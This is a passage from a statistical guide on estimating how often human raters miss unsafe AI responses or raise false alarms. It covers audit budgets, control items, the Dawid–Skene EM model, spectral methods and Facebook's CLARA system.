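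So far we have treated the raters' 100,000 judgments as free, because the developer needed them anyway. A developer who only wants to know the prevalence must decide how to divide a budget between raters and experts. Tenenbein worked out the best split in 1970 for a design called *double sampling*, in which raters judge N items and experts judge a random sample of n of them.

Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, restates the result in terms of a reliability coefficient K, the squared correlation between true and reported labels. In the notation used here, with R for the reported share:

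K = π(1 − π)(1 − m − f)² / [R(1 − R)]

Variance of the estimated prevalence = π(1 − π) × [(1 − K)/n + K/N]

K is 1 for perfect raters, whose judgments make the expert labels unnecessary, and 0 for raters whose judgments carry no information. The raters in the running example have a K of 0.31. If an expert label costs C times as much as a rater's judgment, the best design has experts check this fraction of the items:

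n/N = √[(1 − K) / (K × C)]

| Cost of an expert label, in rater judgments | Best share for experts to check | Variance compared with spending everything on experts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 8% lower |
| 100 | 15% | 21% lower |
| Rater judgments are free | As many as the budget allows | 31% lower |

If an expert label costs less than about 11 times as much as a rater's judgment, the developer would do better to hire only experts.

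Kalton and Anderson report a similar rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, that the expensive test should cost at least 6 times as much as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times or more. Deming also wanted the rare trait to be less than a quarter as common among people who passed the cheap test as in the whole population. The raters in the example narrowly miss this condition, because 1.6% of the responses they pass are unsafe, and a quarter of the overall 5% rate is 1.25%.

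Replacing the raters with an AI judge lowers the cost of the first stage but may not reduce the number of expert labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models judge one another's answers on one set of exam questions, which gave 56 pairings. Only 6 would have reduced the number of human labels needed, and none did on a second set of questions that included images. The results were this poor partly because they used the Rogan–Gladen correction instead of PPI++.

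Erdem added an intermediate stage, which in an audit could be a senior rater. In one example, the intermediate check costs 10 times as much as the cheap one and the definitive check costs 50 times as much. Using all three stages gave 34% less variance than spending the same money on definitive checks alone, and 12% less than using two stages. When the two more expensive checks cost only 2 and 6 times as much as the cheap one, three stages did worse than definitive checks alone. A senior rater who misses the same responses as ordinary raters would also add little.

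### Active auditing

A developer can set a separate chance of audit for every item instead of forming groups, and revise the rule as results come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) studies such a system. In its simulations, three AI judges score 10,000 items. The system sets each item's chance of audit based on its features and scores, aiming for about 2,000 human labels.

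As in any weighted audit, the estimate is valid only if every item has some chance of selection. Auditing only the items that look most likely to be wrong breaks this condition. Klie and colleagues warn that programs for finding annotation errors are useful for correcting a dataset but can give biased estimates of its error rate.

Repairing labels and estimating error rates call for different audits. In the running example, experts who checked only suspicious responses would find a miss in 24% of them, compared with 1.6% of passed responses generally. This is an efficient way to repair the labels, but the experts would learn nothing about the 300 misses among the responses they didn't check. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a repair method that estimates which answer an expert should check next to correct the most results and expose faulty workers. A developer who uses such a method still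 needs a separate random or weighted sample to estimate the error rates.

### Acceptance sampling

A developer may only need to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough to use. For this, Klie and colleagues suggest *acceptance sampling*, in which experts inspect a sample of the labels and reject the whole batch if they find more than a set number of errors.

The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how much risk to accept of rejecting a batch at the first rate or passing one at the second. The stricter of two plans that Klie and colleagues tested passes a batch with 1% wrong labels at least 99% of the time and a batch with 3% wrong labels at most 10% of the time. Experts can check a sample of fixed size, or check one item at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough to pass or reject the batch.

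| Dataset | True error rate | Checks to estimate the rate within 1 point | Checks for a verdict, fixed sample | Average checks for a verdict, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (names in news text) | 6.4% | 803 to 1,389 | 585 | 92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.0% | 992 to 1,993 | 682 | 462 |

The number of checks needed to estimate an error rate depends on whether the developer expects it to be 1% or 3%. Klie and colleagues estimate that acceptance sampling reduces the number of checks by up to 50%. A clearly bad batch, such as CoNLL, fails after far fewer checks. IMDB's error rate lies between the limits for accepting and rejecting a batch, so the verdicts were inconclusive. Under a looser plan, a sample of fixed size for IMDB needed 305 checks, more than the 260 that could have been enough for an estimate.

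The verdict doesn't provide an error rate, so the developer can't use it to correct a total. It also concerns only the overall error rate. If 1% of a batch were unsafe, a rater who called every response safe would pass the strict plan at least 99% of the time. A safety team could avoid this by applying the plan only to the responses that raters called safe and setting a limit on how many of those may be unsafe.

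### How many control items each rater needs

Audits of a whole batch give average error rates. To score individual raters, developers often use control items, which take up time that raters could spend on new work. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived a rule for this trade-off: a worker who answers ℓ items should get about √ℓ control items.

In their basic model, workers estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias and some random noise. The developer estimates the bias from k control items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers across workers. The expected squared error of the result is proportional to:

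(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

More control items improve the estimate of the bias but leave fewer answers to average. For ℓ = 100, the expression is about 0.020 with either 1 or 50 control items. It reaches its minimum of 0.012 with 9 control items, which is close to √ℓ = 10.

The rule depends on several assumptions. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number of control items is about √(3ℓ). If the developer also estimates biases from the ordinary items, by comparing workers with one another, far fewer control items are enough when the model is right. When Liu and colleagues deliberately used a wrong model, this joint method needed almost half of all items to be controls and was still less accurate. They tested the rule on football forecasts, where it worked well, and on students' guesses at the prices of household goods, where it gave somewhat too few controls.

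The derivation also assumes that all workers answer equally many items. In the published reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, one reviewer objected that on real platforms a few people do most of the work. The authors replied that their results should extend to that case. They added that for labels such as safe and unsafe, the best number is still proportional to √ℓ, with a constant that depends on the model.

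The larger difficulty for safety work is that the rule is designed to make combined answers accurate, while an audit is meant to estimate each rater's error rates. Suppose 250 raters judge 400 responses each. Under the rule, each rater gets 20 control items. If 5% of these are unsafe, each rater's miss rate is estimated from a single item. Even if half are unsafe and a rater misses 3 of the 10, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rater's miss rate runs from 7% to 65%.

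A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 81 unsafe control items, which would make up a fifth of the rater's work. Adding that many would also raise the share of unsafe responses in the queue from 5% to about 24%, which could change how the rater judges.

Ten unsafe control items are still enough to tell very good raters from very bad ones. If the developer dismisses anyone who misses three or more of them, a rater with a 10% miss rate has a 7% chance of dismissal and one with a 50% miss rate has a 5% chance of staying.

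Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, used 10 control questions to choose workers for a vote. Their method scores workers on the questions and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each worker's accuracy. In simulations with 31 workers, it chose fewer than 10 of them and did better than hiring as many top scorers as the budget allowed. All the methods they compared improved with more control questions.

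### Borrowing strength across raters

When a rater has judged only a few control items, results from the whole pool can help interpret them. A rater who misses 6 of 10 unsafe items may be a bad rater or an average one who was unlucky. If miss rates in the pool cluster around 30%, bad luck is a plausible explanation.

A common way to formalize this is to assume that the raters' miss rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The developer estimates the parameters from all the raters' results. For a rater who missed x of n unsafe items, the estimate is then:

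(a + x) / (a + b + n)

Suppose miss rates in the pool average 30% and have a standard deviation of 10 points, which corresponds to a = 6 and b = 14. The pool then counts as much as 20 control items:

| Rater's result | Rate from the rater's own items | Estimate using the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed 0 of 10 | 0% | 20% |
| Missed 6 of 10 | 60% | 40% |
| Missed 30 of 50 | 60% | 51% |

These estimates are more accurate on average, but they understate the error rate of an exceptionally bad rater. They are also less accurate if the pool consists of two distinct groups, say with miss rates of 10% and 50%, because they pull every rater's estimate toward a middle value that fits neither group. A developer could estimate separate distributions for groups with different training or experience.

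Differences between raters also affect how many raters an audit should cover. Kalton and Anderson give a formula for surveys that sample people in clusters, such as city blocks. An audit also samples in clusters, because each rater is a cluster of judgments. If each cluster contributes b members of the rare group, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike members of the same cluster are.

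If half of the raters in the pool miss 10% of unsafe responses and the other half miss 50%, ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. The developer then learns as much about the whole pool from auditing 50 unsafe responses, 10 judged by each of five raters, as from auditing 18 that were each judged by a different rater. Spreading the same number of audits across more raters takes the experts no extra time.

### Repeating the audit

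Error rates can change whenever the raters or the model do. Detecting such a change takes more labels than measuring one rate, because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each audit needs about this many unsafe responses:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40% requires an n of 353, which takes about 7,100 random audits each time at 5% prevalence. With the three groups and the best split, roughly 2,600 would be enough.

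A developer could instead run a small audit continuously and watch the accumulated results, but checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing for a change after each of ten equal batches, with a 5% threshold each time, gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Anytime-valid* intervals remain correct however often the developer checks, but they are wider than ordinary ones.

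The classifier that forms the groups may also become less useful with a new model, because it may not detect new ways of hiding harmful content. The estimates would stay unbiased but become less precise. A new pilot after each major release would reveal this, since experts would find more misses among the responses that the classifier had labeled ordinary.

### An illustrative budget

The following budget for the running example is invented. It assumes that an expert needs 3 minutes to label a response and 15 minutes to settle a disagreement.

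| Task | Amount | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refining the policy and practicing on examples | – | 10 |
| Pilot audit | 200 responses | 10 |
| Main audit | 800 responses | 40 |
| Second blind label | 300 responses | 15 |
| Adjudication | 40 disagreements | 10 |
| Confirming control items, two experts each | 100 items | 10 |
| First monthly follow-up | 100 responses | 5 |
| Total | | 100 |

If the pilot leads to the best split, the 1,000 audits should find about 145 unsafe responses. A second expert relabels all of these and about 155 that the first expert called safe. The miss rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.7 points. Random sampling would take about 138 hours of labeling by the first expert to reach the same margin, compared with 50 hours here.

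Narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 2,340 audits, or 117 hours of first labels, while random sampling would require 323 hours. The monthly follow-up is much less precise, with a standard error of about 12 points, so one month's results would reveal only a drastic change. Pooling six months' results would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

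## Inferring each rater's errors from overlapping judgments

A developer can learn about rater error without gold labels by having several raters judge the same items. The agreement rate between two raters doesn't show how often either is wrong, but comparing the votes of three or more provides more information. A rater who often flags responses that the others pass is probably raising false alarms, and one who often passes responses that the others flag is probably missing unsafe ones. The developer can use a statistical model to estimate each rater's miss rate and false-alarm rate from these patterns, assuming that raters err independently.

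### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate, without knowing the right answers, how often the people who fill in patient records make mistakes. In one of their examples, which Walter and Irwig (1988) mention in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, five anaesthetists judged whether the same patients were fit for surgery.

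The model makes three assumptions:

- Each item has one true label, which nobody observes.
- Each rater has a confusion matrix, which stays the same from item to item.
- Among items with the same true label, one rater's errors are independent of another's.

The third assumption often fails in practice, because an item that fools one rater tends to fool others.

Write y_ij = 1 if rater j called item i unsafe and y_ij = 0 if rater j called it safe. Rater j has miss rate m_j and false-alarm rate f_j. If item i is unsafe, the probability of all the votes it received is a product with one factor per rater, which is 1 − m_j for a vote of "unsafe" and m_j for a vote of "safe". If the item is safe, the factors are f_j and 1 − f_j. Multiplying each product by the prevalence of that kind of item gives:

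A_i = π × ∏_j (1 − m_j)^y_ij × m_j^(1 − y_ij)

B_i = (1 − π) × ∏_j f_j^y_ij × (1 − f_j)^(1 − y_ij)

Since nobody knows which case applies, the probability of the votes on item i is A_i + B_i, and the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product over all items:

L = ∏_i (A_i + B_i)

The developer looks for the prevalence and error rates that maximize L. With more than two labels, one term per label replaces A_i and B_i, and the factors come from each rater's full confusion matrix.

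### The algorithm, worked by hand

If the developer knew the true labels, calculating the error rates would be easy, and if the developer knew the error rates, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two. The *E-step* takes the current error rates as correct and calculates the chance that each item is unsafe:

q_i = A_i / (A_i + B_i)

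The *M-step* takes those chances as correct and recalculates the rates by counting. An item with a 60% chance of being unsafe counts as 0.6 of an unsafe item and 0.4 of a safe one:

π = average of q_i over all items

m_j = (sum of q_i over items that rater j passed) / (sum of q_i over all items that rater j judged)

f_j = (sum of 1 − q_i over items that rater j flagged) / (sum of 1 − q_i over all items that rater j judged)

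The two steps repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three raters judge every response in the running example, each with a 30% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate. Two of them flag a response and one passes it. The E-step gives:

A = 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.00735

B = 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.00146

q = 0.00735 / (0.00735 + 0.00146) = 83%

If only one rater flags the response, A is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00315 and B is 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.03502, so the chance that it is unsafe is about 8%. For all 100,000 responses:

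| Votes of "unsafe" | Responses | Chance of being unsafe | Expected unsafe | Of these, missed by a given rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84,185 | 0.2% | 135 | 135 |
| 1 | 11,451 | 8% | 945 | 630 |
| 2 | 2,643 | 83% | 2,205 | 735 |
| 3 | 1,721 | 99.6% | 1,715 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 5,000 | 1,500 |

The M-step divides 1,500 by 5,000 and gets a miss rate of 30%, the same rate the E-step started with. An iteration that starts from the correct rates returns those same rates, so the algorithm stops there.

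In practice the developer doesn't know the rates and has to start somewhere else. A common choice is to treat the majority vote as the truth. Here the majority calls 4,364 responses unsafe, and each rater passed 881 of them, a miss rate of only 20%. This figure is too low because when two raters miss the same unsafe response, the majority vote turns their misses into correct answers. The algorithm then corrects it gradually:

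| | Prevalence | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4.4% | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| After 1 round | 4.3% | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| After 2 rounds | 4.4% | 25.4% | 4.2% |
| After 3 rounds | 4.5% | 26.3% | 4.2% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |

The miss rate takes more than ten rounds to come within half a percentage point of 30%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", though each round takes a computer very little time.

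### How this differs from a vote

The label the model rates most probable can differ from the majority's. In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two of three annotators choose a label that applies to 20% of items, and the most accurate of the three chooses the other label. The majority's label has an 11% chance of being right. These probabilities also depend on how common each label is. If 1% of the responses in the running example were unsafe instead of 5%, a response that two of three raters flagged would have a 49% chance of being unsafe instead of 83%.

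Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that a biased annotator can provide as much information as a more accurate one. For example, if a strict rater flags 30% of safe responses but misses almost no unsafe ones, a "safe" label from that rater is strong evidence that the response is safe. A rater who calls everything safe provides no information, despite being right about 95% of the responses in the running example. The factor for that rater's vote is 1 in both A and B, so it cancels out of q.

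### Why three raters can be enough

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. When three raters judge the same responses, their error rates can be identifiable. The easiest way to see why is to look at how often they flag the same ones.

Each rater in the example flags 7.3% of responses. If the votes were unrelated, two raters would both flag 0.073² = 0.53% of them. In fact they both flag 2.60%. Call the excess c, which is 0.0207 here. When errors are independent, the excess for raters 1 and 2 is:

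c₁₂ = π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂

J is Youden's J, or 1 − m − f, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction. With only two raters, we can't tell how much of the excess comes from each. A third rater makes this possible because J₁/J₂ = c₁₃/c₂₃, so the better of the first two raters is the one whose votes track the third rater's more closely.

This still leaves the prevalence mixed up with the Js. The last piece comes from how all three votes vary together. Let t be the average, over all responses, of (y₁ − R₁)(y₂ − R₂)(y₃ − R₃), where R is each rater's flagged share. Then:

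t / √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π))

In the example, t is 0.0123 and the ratio is 4.13, which corresponds to a prevalence of 5%. Then J = √(0.0207 / 0.0475) = 0.66, the false-alarm rate is R − πJ = 0.073 − 0.033 = 0.04, and the miss rate is 1 − 0.66 − 0.04 = 0.30. The calculation uses no gold labels. The method fails if any of the three raters has a J of 0, because that rater's excesses are then also 0.

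Walter and Irwig give a general counting rule. If R raters each judge every item as positive or negative, the shares of items with each combination of judgments provide 2^R − 1 independent values. The model has 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates per rater and the prevalence.

| Raters | Unknowns | Independent shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With three raters, the model usually fits the data exactly whether or not its assumptions hold, so a good fit is no evidence for them. With a fourth rater, the data provide six more independent shares than the model has unknowns, which lets the developer test the fit.

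Walter and Irwig apply the model to three experienced readers who each examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening around the lungs. The results look much like the running example:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, majority as truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Miss rate, model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error, in points | 11.2 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
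| False-alarm rate, model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The estimated prevalence was 5.4%, or about 90 men, which explains the large standard errors. Reader 2 appears the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the votes are also consistent with readers 1 and 3 making correlated errors. The X-rays alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

When its assumptions hold, the model makes efficient use of cheap judgments. Suppose three raters with the same error rates judge 1,000 responses from the running example. The standard error of their shared miss rate is then about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points when experts check one rater's judgments on a random 1,000 responses. If the three raters judged all 100,000 responses, it would be about 0.75 points. At that size, random variation matters much less than whether the raters err independently.

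### Two raters and two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters are enough to estimate error rates if they judge items from two populations with different prevalences and have the same error rates in both. The shares of items receiving each of the four possible pairs of yes-or-no judgments sum to one, so each population provides three independent shares. The six shares match the six unknowns: two error rates for each rater and one prevalence for each population.

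A developer could treat ordinary user requests as one population and deliberate attempts to provoke the model as the other. The assumption that error rates are equal in both populations is the weak point, because provoked responses may be harder or easier to judge, and error rates can shift with prevalence, as they did in the experiments with images of blood cells. The two prevalences must also differ substantially, because the second population adds no information if they are equal.

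Developers sometimes use the model with two raters and one population. In *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) had two AI models sort more than 35,000 code comments by the kind of task the programmer had used AI for, then combined the two sets of labels with Dawid–Skene. With six labels, two raters produce 35 independent proportions, but the model has 65 unknowns, so many different sets of confusion matrices would fit the data equally well. The combined labels must therefore depend partly on the algorithm's starting point or on outside information, such as the researchers' 500 hand-labeled comments.

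### Swapped labels and poor starting points

Even with enough raters, the votes alone don't show which group of items is the unsafe one. The equations above determine π(1 − π), which is the same for a prevalence of 5% and one of 95%. In the second solution to the running example, 95% of the responses are unsafe, and raters miss 96% of these and wrongly flag 70% of the safe ones. This solution gives every vote the same probability as the correct one does.

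Common sense rules it out here, but an algorithm needs an explicit rule. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) divide the raters into three groups and assume that, within each group, the correct label is on average more probable than any particular wrong one, so not every rater has to be accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

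The algorithm can also get stuck. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and EM may stop at a lower one. The simplest way to get stuck is to start with every rater's J at 0. Every item then has the same chance of being unsafe, so the M-step gives each rater the same flag rate for safe and unsafe items, and later rounds change nothing.

The usual remedies are to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, or to start from the majority vote. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority vote as more common than spectral methods and as requiring less computation.

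*Spectral methods* calculate a starting point directly, much as the excesses c and the three-way average t gave the error rates above. Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the raters into three groups, and average the votes on each item within each group.
2. Measure how the averages vary together, both two at a time and all three at once.
3. Solve for each group's average confusion matrix and the prevalence of each label.
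4. Find each rater's own matrix from how that rater's votes vary with the average of another group.
5. Run at least one round of EM from there.

They proved that, under mild conditions and with enough raters and items, even one round of EM gives nearly the best accuracy any method could achieve. In their experiments, the method matched the most accurate existing approach and outperformed several others. The proof relies on the model's independence assumption, so its guarantee doesn't hold when raters share errors.

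### When few raters see the same items

Two raters from a large pool seldom judge many of the same responses. Suppose three of 250 raters judge each of the 100,000 responses, so that each rater judges 1,200. If the developer assigns the responses at random, a given pair of raters will have about ten in common, of which an average of about 0.5 will be unsafe. Most sets of three raters will have no responses in common.

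Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping raters. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, instead estimate the confusion matrices from how often each pair of raters gives each combination of labels. For the same accuracy, estimating how two raters vote together takes fewer shared items than estimating how three do, by a factor that grows with the number of labels.

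Pairs carry less information, so the method needs another assumption. The simplest version is that, for each label, at least one rater almost never gives it to an item of another kind. The raters in the running example come fairly close for "unsafe", which they give to only 4% of safe responses, but not for "safe", which they give to 30% of unsafe ones. One well-trained person who shares some items with every other rater would be enough, and an expert could fill this role. If the developer doesn't know who is well trained, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning the work so that every pair of raters shares some items. They also developed a slower algorithm for pools without a highly reliable rater.

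In large pools some pairs will still have no items in common. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, fill these gaps with the help of designated raters. Suppose raters A and B have never judged the same response. The developer has rater C judge some of A's responses and rater D some of B's, and makes sure that C and D also share some. For safe-or-unsafe labels, the missing excess is then:

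c(A, B) = c(A, C) × c(B, D) / c(C, D)

If C and D are nearly guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the result is unreliable, so the designated raters should be good. Once the gaps are filled, the method needs only one set of specialists among all the raters. An earlier version needed two separate groups of raters, each with a specialist for every label.

All these methods need some overlap. If each response in the running example has only one judgment, the developer has to pay for extra judgments, perhaps on a few thousand randomly chosen responses.

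### Adding gold labels

Without gold labels, a model can assign high probabilities to labels that experts would dispute. Passonneau and Carpenter had 228 crowdworkers choose the dictionary sense of 45 words, each in about 1,000 sentences, with up to 25 judgments per sentence. For 42 of the words, their model gave 80% of its labels a probability above 99%. Yet in 19% of cases for the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose "fill or meet a want or need" and most crowdworkers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's editors later removed the sense the crowdworkers preferred.

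The high probabilities describe what raters would agree on if none were careless. In safety work, gold labels connect that consensus to the developer's policy, and there are several ways to include them in the model.

The most direct way to use the audited labels is to fix the true label of each audited item. The E-step sets q to 1 for items with a gold label of unsafe and to 0 for those with a gold label of safe, and treats all other items as before. If the experts also make mistakes, the developer can instead treat the experts as raters, as Han and colleagues do.

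Gold labels can also provide the algorithm's starting values. If an audit finds a miss rate of 30%, that is a better starting value than the 20% estimated from the majority vote.

A third way is to use prior distributions, which act like imaginary results added to the counts in the M-step. *ICLabel* (2019) describes a project in which experts and volunteers classified signals from recordings of brain activity. The researchers gave both groups priors that assumed good performance, but made the experts' priors strong and the volunteers' weak, so the volunteers' labels could quickly outweigh the prior while the experts' labels kept most of their weight. The researchers excluded anyone who had submitted fewer than ten labels.

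How much a small gold set adds depends on which items the experts check. The following figures are for 1,000 responses from the running example, with three judgments each and raters who share the same error rates and err independently:

| Gold labels | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 points |
| 200 at random | 5.5 points |
| The 141 or so responses on which raters disagree | 4.2 points |
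| All 1,000 | 3.7 points |

The 200 random gold labels help about as much as another 2,500 ordinary judgments would. Checking only the disagreements is even more efficient. If the choice of items depends only on the votes, this method needs no weights, because the model already accounts for the unanimous items. But experts who check only disagreements never see the responses that all three raters passed, so they can't find unsafe responses that all three missed. A developer should therefore keep part of the audit for unanimous votes. The model predicts that only about 1 in 600 of the unanimously passed responses is unsafe, and finding many more would show that its assumptions are wrong.

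A very small gold set is enough to determine which label is which. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) used a random sample of about five gold items per label for this.

### Models that pool raters

Dawid–Skene estimates every rater separately, which works badly for raters with few judgments. Bayesian versions can share information across the pool, as the Beta distribution did for control items, and they also give a range of plausible values for each rate. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) compared the two approaches on data with five labels per item. The separate estimates varied much more from judge to judge than the pooled ones. The researchers thought the pooled estimates were closer to the truth because the judges were well trained, but they had no gold labels to check this.

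Paun and colleagues, who did have gold labels, compared six models and majority voting on four language datasets. On two small datasets, every method did about equally well. The other two were RTE, which has 800 items with two possible labels, and Phrase Detectives, which comes from an online game whose players decide, for example, whether a phrase refers to something new or something already mentioned.

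| Method | Correct labels, RTE | Correct labels, Phrase Detectives | Correlation of estimated and actual rater accuracy, Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% | 0.77 |
| One confusion matrix for everyone | 89% | 87% | 0.75 |
| Dawid–Skene, separate matrices | 92% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Dawid–Skene, pooled | 93% | 89% | 0.76 |
| MACE | 93% | 93% | 0.86 |

MACE gives each rater a probability of answering correctly and a set of favorite labels they use otherwise. A model that assumes all raters are equally good did no better than voting. Partial pooling was the best or joint best choice on RTE, but did much worse than separate matrices for each rater on Phrase Detectives. Paun and colleagues explain that the partially pooled model assumes a single population of raters, but in the Phrase Detectives game a few excellent players made most of the judgments and many other players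 were weak.

Separate matrices, by contrast, can fit chance patterns in small datasets. Plain Dawid–Skene did this on the smallest dataset, which had 177 items, and so was the worst of the six at predicting held-out judgments. A developer with many judgments per rater, or with a clear mix of strong and weak raters, should therefore lean toward separate estimates. Pooling suits a trained team with few judgments per rater.

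The game also had seven players who admitted to answering without trying. Paun and colleagues examined one of them in detail. That player answered "new" at least 92% of the time, whatever the true label, a habit that is easy to see in a confusion matrix. Because most phrases are new, the median accuracy of the seven players was still 55%.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) uses a model for ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 that takes the order of the scores into account, so that giving a 4 in place of a 5 counts as a smaller error than giving a 1.

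### Estimating errors from an agreement score

*When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a transition matrix when a developer has only a summary of how often raters agree, but this requires much stronger assumptions. All raters must have the same matrix, their errors must be independent, and the developer must know how common each label is. The matrix must also be symmetric, meaning that raters label unsafe items "safe" at the same rate as they label safe items "unsafe".

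With two labels, if everyone has the same error rate e in both directions, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

e = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

Two raters in the running example agree on 90.6% of responses, which gives an e of 4.9%. This is close to the true overall error rate of 5.3%, but the estimate assumes equal rates of misses and false alarms, so it can't show the difference between them, which is the most important thing to measure in a safety audit.

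The general method finds the matrix by adjusting the agreement table for how common each label is, then taking its matrix square root. To take the square root, Bucarelli and colleagues assume that raters confuse only labels that are equally common. This is reasonable for one of their examples, a balanced set of animal pictures, but it fails badly when 5% of responses are unsafe.

### CLARA at Facebook

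Facebook, now Meta, has used a model of this kind on a large scale. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *CLARA*, describe a system that combines the decisions of people who review content for policy violations. It estimates four things:

- the prevalence of each label
- each reviewer's confusion matrix
- the true label of each item, with a measure of certainty
- how the scores of machine-learning classifiers are distributed among items with each true label

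The last of these lets a classifier act as an extra reviewer. CLARA estimates all the unknown quantities together by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a random value for each one given the current values of the others. This gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, whereas EM gives a single best estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the company used CLARA to measure how common violations are, assess reviewers and reduce the number of reviews. In their experiments, the estimates of violation rates were unbiased even when reviewer quality changed. CLARA has this advantage over correcting new data with old error rates because it estimates prevalence and reviewers' errors together.

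The system requests another review only when its estimate for an item is still too uncertain. According to Facebook, this saved up to 20% of reviews in one deployment, compared with majority voting. That figure doesn't show how accurate the resulting decisions were, and the company's published curve of accuracy against the number of reviews comes from simulated labels and mistakes.

The certainty threshold must be set carefully when violations are rare. In the running example, a single vote of "safe" lowers the chance that a response is unsafe from 5% to 1.6%. If the system stopped whenever this chance fell below 2%, it would pass 92,700 responses after one judgment each, including 1,500 unsafe ones. A threshold of 1% would require a second vote of "safe", and only 450 unsafe responses would receive two such votes from independent raters. This would take more than 90,000 extra judgments.

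The data in such systems are also sparse. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which describes a successor to CLARA, reports that violations often make up less than 0.1% of content and that an item typically gets no more than three labels. Reviewers therefore judge a sample that a classifier has enriched with likely violations. The model initially assumes that reviewers classify 80% of violating items and 80% of harmless ones correctly, and its estimates for a reviewer with few judgments will stay close to 80%. It also lets each reviewer's error rates vary with the classifier's score, because reviewers err more often on some violating items than on others.

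## Estimating error rates from a classifier and anchor points

The methods in the previous section need several judgments of the same item, but developers often have only one. They can still compare each judgment with judgments of similar items. If raters flagged 70 of 100 nearly identical threats, they presumably missed the other 30. A classifier trained on the raters' labels extends this comparison to the whole dataset by learning how often raters flag each kind of response. Under certain assumptions, developers can work out the raters' error rates from the classifier's predictions without any gold labels.

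### From reported labels to true ones

Let x stand for everything about a response that the classifier can use, such as its text. Write q(x) for the probability that a response like x is truly unsafe, and r(x) for the probability that a rater flags it. A flag is either a correct judgment of an unsafe response or a false alarm about a safe one. If the error rates depend only on the true label, then:

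r(x) = q(x) × (1 − m) + [1 − q(x)] × f = f + (1 − m − f) × q(x)

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to one kind of response instead of a whole batch. In the running example, r(x) = 0.04 + 0.66 × q(x):

| Chance that the response is unsafe | Chance that a rater flags it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 63.4% |
| 100% | 70% |

An *anchor point* is an item whose features leave no doubt about its true class. At an unsafe anchor, q(x) is 1, so a rater reports "unsafe" with probability 1 − m = 0.70 and "safe" with probability m = 0.30. These probabilities form the "unsafe" row of the transition matrix. At a safe anchor, the corresponding probabilities are 0.04 and 0.96, which form the "safe" row.

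The same reasoning works with more labels. If T_kj is the matrix entry for true label k and reported label j, then:

P(reported j, given x) = sum over k of T_kj × P(true k, given x)

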